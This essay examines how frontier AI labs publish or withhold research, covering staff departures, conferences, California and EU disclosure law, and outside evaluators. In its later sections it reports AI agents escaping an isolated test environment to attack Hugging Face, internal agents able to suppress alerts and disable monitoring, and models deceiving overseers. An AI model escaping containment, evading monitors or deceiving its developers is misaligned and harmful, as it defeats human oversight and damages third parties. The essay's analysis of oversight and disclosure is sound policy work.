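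Carlini wanted researchers to learn from each other's findings about security flaws, and he wanted scientific papers without publicity language or legal hedging. He did not complain about losing prestige. He had briefly considered applying for a faculty job, but he thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and he wanted to influence large models before companies released them. A conference could help him reach other researchers, but nothing in his account suggests that he needed its approval.

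Carlini also accepted that Anthropic would keep some work secret. As he understood the company's position, it didn't publish its work on training the best models and designing products because it didn't consider that research, but safety work should be public because every company needed it. He acknowledged that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether others would get the same assurances. Researchers with his reputation can negotiate over publication, while most new recruits can't.

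Other DeepMind staff have complained anonymously. Some told the Financial Times that the limits were a direct reason for leaving, according to ITdaily. Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, quotes a current researcher who could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper now. A former researcher said the company had come to care more about products than about getting results to the public. These complaints concern DeepMind's purpose as much as personal credit, since someone with all the recognition they wanted could still object to working on a chatbot after joining a research lab.

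The figures on departures fit this explanation, but they also fit others. According to Zeki, DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Its researchers think the tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including cash offers from competitors, poor morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

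Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's report, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least 60% therefore chose companies that also withhold how they train their leading models, which suggests that most didn't leave mainly to publish capabilities research. Some may have moved to do safety work that Anthropic would let them publish, as Carlini did, but Zeki's categories don't separate them.

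Anthropic has also kept recruiting despite its policy against publishing most capabilities research. In 2025 it hired 22 people for each one who left, although any company growing that fast would have a high ratio, because most of its staff have just arrived.

Specialists in language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of the people leaving DeepMind but only 15.6% of those joining. DeepMind gained ground in robotics and machine learning for science, where it publishes more freely. Publication limits could explain this pattern, but so could higher salaries elsewhere, because competitors pay the most for language-model specialists.

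Start-up founders can promise to publish research because they set their company's rules. When Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, the company said it would often publish blog posts, papers and code. It has since presented some of its best-known research on its own blog, so its recruits can get public credit without waiting for reviewers, though nobody outside the company knows how many joined for that reason.

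The promise to publish is not typical of the best-known companies founded by DeepMind staff. Reflection AI, which two of them started in 2024, has promised open weights, but that doesn't commit it to explaining its methods. Nolan describes two other companies and mentions no promise to publish from either. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence after nearly 13 years at DeepMind. Jeff Dean and three colleagues left Google to start Discovery Loop in August 2026.

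Some evidence suggests that company researchers want prestige as well as publicity when they are free to submit. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) found that industrial AI authors publish selectively, take longer to publish, and concentrate on more prestigious venues than academics do. If they only wanted to make a result available, they could stop at a preprint. However, on one of the measures behind this finding, the difference between academic, mixed and industrial teams was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09). A company author may also choose the venue for the sake of a doctoral student on the team who needs the paper more.

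Frontier labs have not abandoned NeurIPS, either. Google contributed the most papers until 2025, when Tsinghua University overtook it, according to an AI World analysis cited by The Wire China. The change in rank doesn't show that Google's output fell. For this December's meeting, NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than last year, and accepted 102, so researchers still want to meet and organise events there. Neither the ranking nor the number of proposals shows how many researchers would change a project to satisfy the conference.

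Companies offer researchers more and more ways to get attention without a conference. Stanford HAI observes that corporate labs increasingly favour technical blogs and product launches over peer-reviewed papers. A launch can reach millions of people in a day, but most of them can't judge who solved the hard problem. Peer recognition has to come from the relatively few researchers who can, and many of them now work at the same handful of labs. A senior capabilities researcher may therefore get much of the recognition that matters from colleagues who have seen the secret work.

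Safety staff are the people at frontier labs most likely to submit to conferences and care about the result. Their employers let them publish more than capabilities researchers, and they often need outsiders to accept their conclusions. A favourable review from independent experts can help with that. But safety staff can also post their work on their company's website, and other people develop most of the methods that make the company's models more powerful.

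### Surveys and hiring records that could settle the question

There appears to be no public survey asking researchers at frontier labs what they would give up for a conference paper. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which surveyed and interviewed AI safety and ethics researchers, comes closest in subject. They did not rate career and publication pressures highly as a barrier to research involving human participants, though the pressures were severe for a few. This finding concerns only one kind of research and doesn't show how much the researchers wanted papers.

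A survey of lab researchers and recent recruits could adapt the questions that Sauermann and Roach put to junior life scientists. It would ask for the lowest salary each person would accept in three versions of the same job:

| Version | What the researcher may publish | Lowest acceptable salary (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Nothing | $600,000 |
| Preprints only | Papers and blog posts, but no conference submissions | $520,000 |
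| Conferences too | Preprints and conference papers | $510,000 |

In this example, publication is worth $90,000 a year, but the conference accounts for only $10,000 of it. Stern's method would measure the $90,000 but not the small share that depends on conferences. A conference's leverage depends on *V* − *A*, the gap between the value of acceptance and that of the best alternative, which corresponds roughly to the $10,000. Comparing answers from junior and senior staff, and from capabilities and safety staff, would show whose behaviour a conference might be able to change.

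People don't always act as they say they would in surveys, so hiring records would be a useful check. The records would need to include rejected applicants, because finding that 90% of a lab's new researchers have conference papers would mean little if 90% of the rejected applicants had them too. Frontier labs already have these records, and could compare applicants who had similar code, references and interview scores but different conference publication records.

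## How outside norms can reach frontier labs when the work is not submitted

A conference can't reject work that a frontier lab doesn't submit, but it has other ties to these labs. It helps train the people they hire, uses their staff as reviewers and organisers, and sells them space to recruit. Governments and outside evaluators can also ask about work that a lab has never tried to publish.

### Students, reviewers and sponsors

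A doctoral student who submits six papers to NeurIPS fills in the checklist six times and may have to answer an ethics reviewer. If any of this becomes a habit, the student takes it to a first job. New recruits make up much of the staff at frontier labs. At the growth rates Zeki reported, about half of OpenAI's researchers and engineers and 60% of Anthropic's would have arrived within the past year, even if nobody had left. Some came from other companies, but many must have learned to write papers under conference rules.

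Staff sometimes change what a technology company does. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google did not renew it. After the protest Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. Nothing connects the employees' objections to a conference, and no study appears to have followed researchers who published at conferences into a lab to see whether the conferences' rules still affect what they do.

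Another problem is that the checklist teaches students to document an experiment and write a paragraph about possible harm. At a lab, managers decide what to train and when to release it, so a new engineer could remember every question on the checklist and never have a chance to ask one.

Lab staff who review papers apply the conference's ethics code to other people's work, and may then raise the same questions at their own company. The best evidence is the claim that Microsoft and DeepMind started internal ethics reviews after NeurIPS introduced its own. But Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, helped run the first NeurIPS ethics review, so DeepMind may have supplied some of the ideas it later adopted.

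Company staff have also helped write NeurIPS's rules. Two of the four program chairs who introduced the broader-impact statement in 2020 worked at DeepMind and Facebook. Three of the four who replaced it with a checklist in 2021 worked at Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Since company researchers were program chairs both when NeurIPS tightened its rules and when it loosened them, they can't simply have been protecting their employers. But an organiser whose employer hides its training data is still unlikely to propose that NeurIPS reject every paper whose training data is undisclosed.

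Sponsorship has an advantage over the other routes because the conference makes an agreement with the company itself. NeurIPS could sell recruiting stands only to companies that publish a system card on the day they release a model. The organisers could check this in minutes, without judging whether a method was dangerous.

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency used a cruder method in March 2021, when it suspended Google's sponsorship after the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led the company's ethical AI team. Google did not bring either back. That conference is small, and NeurIPS could withhold more because labs meet many of the people they want to hire there.

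A lab that lost its stand could rent a hotel room near the venue and invite the same students, and the conference would lose money that it may need for student travel. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR could act together so that no sponsor could switch between them, but they couldn't do much to stop labs from holding their own events nearby. A sponsor, like an author, will accept a condition only if going elsewhere would be worse. Most labs already issue system cards, so they might agree to issue them on time, but they would be very unlikely to describe their training data in exchange for a stand.

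### Recombinant DNA after 1976

American biotechnology companies once followed safety rules that did not bind them. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and many worried about what the altered organisms might do outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines that prohibited a few experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. The guidelines bound only federally funded work, because NIH could enforce them only by withdrawing grants. They did not bind a company spending its own money, much as NeurIPS's rules do not bind a lab that doesn't submit papers there.

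Companies largely complied. Eli Lilly, for example, asked NIH for permission to exceed the guidelines' ten-litre limit on cultures when it wanted to produce insulin, although NIH was not funding the work. In 1980 NIH set up a voluntary scheme that let companies register projects without exposing trade secrets. The evidence of compliance comes mostly from requests like Lilly's and from the companies' own statements, because federal inspectors did not routinely check them. Federal funding did not guarantee compliance. In 1977 it emerged that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a ring of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified in its federally funded insulin research.

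Several pressures worked together, and only some of them exist for AI:

| Pressure | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| State and local law | Cambridge, Massachusetts, extended the guidelines to all work in the city in 1977; New York and Maryland passed laws too | California and New York have laws, mainly about disclosure |
| Fear of federal law | Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, but passed none | Weaker, since the White House has chosen a voluntary accord |
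| Liability | A company that had an accident after ignoring the accepted standard would have been hard to defend in court | California has sued OpenAI, but there is no equally accepted standard |
| Product approval | The Food and Drug Administration said in 1978 that it planned to ask for proof of compliance | No US agency has to approve a model before a company sells it |
| Ties to universities | Many founders and advisers still held academic posts where the guidelines applied | Labs hire academics, who then mostly work under company rules |

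Companies feared that if they ignored the DNA guidelines, Congress would replace them with something stricter. Frontier labs have less reason to fear that now. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 signalled that the government would not regulate them for the time being, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Complying with the DNA guidelines also became less burdensome because NIH relaxed them repeatedly once the experiments turned out to be safer than biologists had feared, a discovery AI companies can't count on repeating.

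NIH's rules also covered how people did an experiment, whereas conference rules mostly cover how they present it. Cambridge could turn NIH's rules into an ordinance because they already specified what a laboratory had to do. A city that adopted the NeurIPS checklist would only have a list of things to mention in a paper. To have a similar effect, conferences would need to agree on rules that other institutions could adopt for training and testing models.

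Outside norms could reach frontier labs through SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", according to the bill text posted by the law firm Sidley. The state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework, so a norm that began at a conference could become enforceable once a company had written it down. But the company still decides what to write, and it might prefer vague promises after seeing a rival fined for breaking a specific one.

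### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the safety report, usually called a model card or system card, that it had promised for such models. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, traced the promise to three agreements. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies promised to publish reports on major releases more powerful than existing models. The reports would cover safety tests, limitations, effects on society and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Google accepted a G7 code with similar terms that October and made further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

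Google told Nolan and Kahn on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". It published a short one in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and more detail later. Google had been calling the first version experimental, although the public could already use it. Google did not answer Nolan and Kahn's questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model, although it had committed in Seoul to explain how outsiders took part in its risk assessments.

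The three-week delay mattered because people using Gemini 2.5 Pro in early April had to decide whether to trust it without knowing how it had done in Google's safety tests. A paper's readers can wait, even though NeurIPS takes about twenty weeks to decide on a submission.

Google may have thought it was keeping its word, because the promises left so much to its judgement. They set no deadline, and the Seoul commitments exempted some commercially sensitive information. The promises also carried no penalty. OpenAI had also been late that year, publishing the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that if companies kept failing this way, lawmakers would have to set requirements they couldn't avoid.

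### What the law makes public

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 300 times the total for GPT-3. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A company that released a model before publishing its report, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be breaking the law if the model was above the threshold. Calling the model experimental would probably not help, because deployment means giving it to others for almost any purpose except developing or evaluating it.

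The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Goodwin (2025) notes that a system card can serve as the report, so many labs could comply by adding to a document they already produce.

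A developer may remove information from the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, ZwillGen explains. It must say why and keep the full version for five years, according to PolicyRisk. The Seoul commitments also let companies withhold some details from the public, but asked them to share those details with their home governments. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the threshold and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

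New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027, and closely follows the California law. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The bill New York's legislature first passed would also have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that clause was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

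The European Union asks for much more technical detail but makes little of it public. Under the AI Act, companies selling a general-purpose model in the EU have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025 and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office must keep the documents confidential.

| | GPT-3 paper (NeurIPS 2020) | California and New York, public | EU, public | EU AI Office, in confidence |
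|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Both given | Not required | Not required | Both |
| Compute | Total operations | Not required | Not required | Total operations, training time and energy use |
| Training data | Named datasets with proportions | A summary, under a separate California law | A summary with main sources and rough amounts | Types, origins, amounts and selection methods |
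| Training method | Described, with settings | Not required | Not required | Methods and main design choices |
| Risks | A section on broader impacts | Catastrophic-risk assessments, for large developers | A summary, where needed to manage the risk | A full report for the most powerful models |

EU officials can therefore obtain nearly everything that OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report, but outside researchers can't. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to somewhat more than the public, including a description of the architecture, though they may learn the model's size only as a range.

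The public summary of training data is the main exception, and it would have addressed part of Ben Schmidt's complaint about GPT-4. A large company has to list the big public datasets it used and the top 10% of the web domains it collected text from, but it doesn't have to say how much text it took from each. The official template's highest band for total text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so Llama 3.1, with 15.6 trillion, and Qwen3, with 36 trillion, would fall in the same band.

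Early results do not suggest that Europe has made companies more open about training. Many of them signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show they comply with the Act. In Wan and colleagues' transparency index, signatories scored slightly higher than other companies in 2025, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. More open companies may also have been more willing to sign. The index came out before the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, so later editions will be a better test.

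A confidential file may still affect what a lab does, because an official can ask why a company's account of its safety tests doesn't match its training records, which conference reviewers never see. But an official can't build on the method and won't teach it to anyone, so the EU has restored some of the checking that publication allowed but not the sharing of methods.

### Models that stay inside the company

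A lab can use its best model for months before selling it, or never sell it. The lab doesn't have to publish a conference paper about such a model, and it may not write a system card either. One OpenAI model produced 722 mathematical manuscripts, and when the results came out, OpenAI had not publicly released the model or described how it was trained.

In California, only deployment triggers the public report. According to Latham & Watkins, a company's published framework still has to explain how the company governs internal use of its frontier models and protects the weights of unreleased ones. A large developer also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Mayer Brown says these summaries are due every three months or at another reasonable interval the developer chooses. McGuireWoods describes them as confidential,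 so the public can read a company's general account of how it handles internal models but not its findings about a particular one.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents. According to IAPP, these include loss of control over a model that could cause death or injury, and models using deception to get around monitoring. If a model escaped but damaged only computers, that might not count as the first kind of incident.

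The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act applies to models that a company places on the market. Its preamble excludes a company's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. This exclusion would probably cover a model that helps staff summarise meetings, but a company could argue either way about a model that writes training data or code for its next commercial product.

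General laws can apply to internal models too. In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models under test escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. One of the models had not been released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI that November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models, and that it missed signs that agents had already escaped.

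Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No conference could ask for anything comparable. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab had identified.

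The complaint cites OpenAI's own report that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, the Associated Press reports. Lawyers at other labs may conclude that candour about internal models is legally risky. But Bonta also complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations, so silence carries a legal risk too. Labs will have more reason to publish such findings if the court treats voluntary disclosure as a point in OpenAI's favour, and less if it mainly uses the disclosures as evidence against the company.

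California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier labs who raise concerns about frontier models, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for those concerns. This gives researchers who learned to care about safety elsewhere a way to act on it. But the law covers warnings about serious danger, so it doesn't help a researcher who just wants to publish an interesting method.

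### Evaluators and the right to publish

Outside evaluators test AI models and companies' safeguards, and could in principle tell the public what a lab would not. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) classifies evaluations by their independence. A company's own tests are first-party, contracted research is second-party, and research without a contract is third-party. The industry usually calls all outside evaluators third parties, but under this definition an evaluator working inside a lab under an agreement is a second party.

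Researchers without a company contract can publish what they like, but they can test only what the company has released, and may fear a lawsuit or a blocked account. In a 2024 open letter published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, researchers asked companies for legal and technical protection. Evaluators with a contract can examine unreleased models, but the company can restrict what they say.

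After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as recently as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which cited two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have lab employees watch the evaluators at work.

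Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Reuters had also seen a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

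Researchers had set out what they wanted in September, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a group of evaluation organisations, and more than 200 researchers eventually signed its letter, including Geoffrey Hinton. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators that November. One of them, the nonprofit Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which makes a comparison possible:

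| | Researchers' letter | Transluce's six-week pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff doing similar risk assessments | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Choice of people | Organisations not owned or governed by a frontier company | OpenAI approves each staff member |
| Editorial control | With the evaluator | With Transluce |
| Redactions | Temporary, and only for a short list of reasons | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
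| Internal-only models | No special exception | No public results |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None, though OpenAI provides computing and equipment |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most here, because the public has no other way to learn about them. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its developers, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report, but it could not include the finding in its public report. Transluce will, however, say publicly what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This puts useful pressure on OpenAI, which can't hide its refusals without visibly breaking the agreement's spirit of openness.

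Apollo Research, another of the four, may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on thezvi. He welcomes the work but points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

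Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators would not see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that such evaluations have no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

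Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI fired three of them in October for violating its rules on sensitive information, and two said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the possibility of being fired may be enough to deter other employees from talking to evaluators.

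The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had already shown how access can affect a report. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received a more complete set of records only on the last visit. They told Reuters that OpenAI's feedback had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They said OpenAI had also redacted non-public information, but that they had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

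Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the evaluators are independent even before they enter a lab. He points to staff who have moved between labs, evaluators and the charities that fund them, such as the head of one forum member, who used to advise OpenAI on policy. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he argues that the forum's own standard overlooks recent employment, pending job offers and the hope of being invited back. Such links don't show that anyone has changed a finding, and people who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. The hope of being invited back is the more serious problem, because it would remain even if every evaluator came from outside the industry.

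Conference reviewers don't depend on authors in this way, because authors can't choose their reviewers, decide what they may quote or control whether they review again. A company could make its evaluators much less dependent on it by letting someone else select and pay them.

Giving evaluators full editorial control would not restore what readers got from the GPT-3 paper. Even the researchers' letter allows a lab to redact intellectual property for a limited time, and an evaluator's job is to assess a model's risks rather than explain how to build it. A report that met the letter's terms could establish that a model evades its monitors without explaining how the company trained it.
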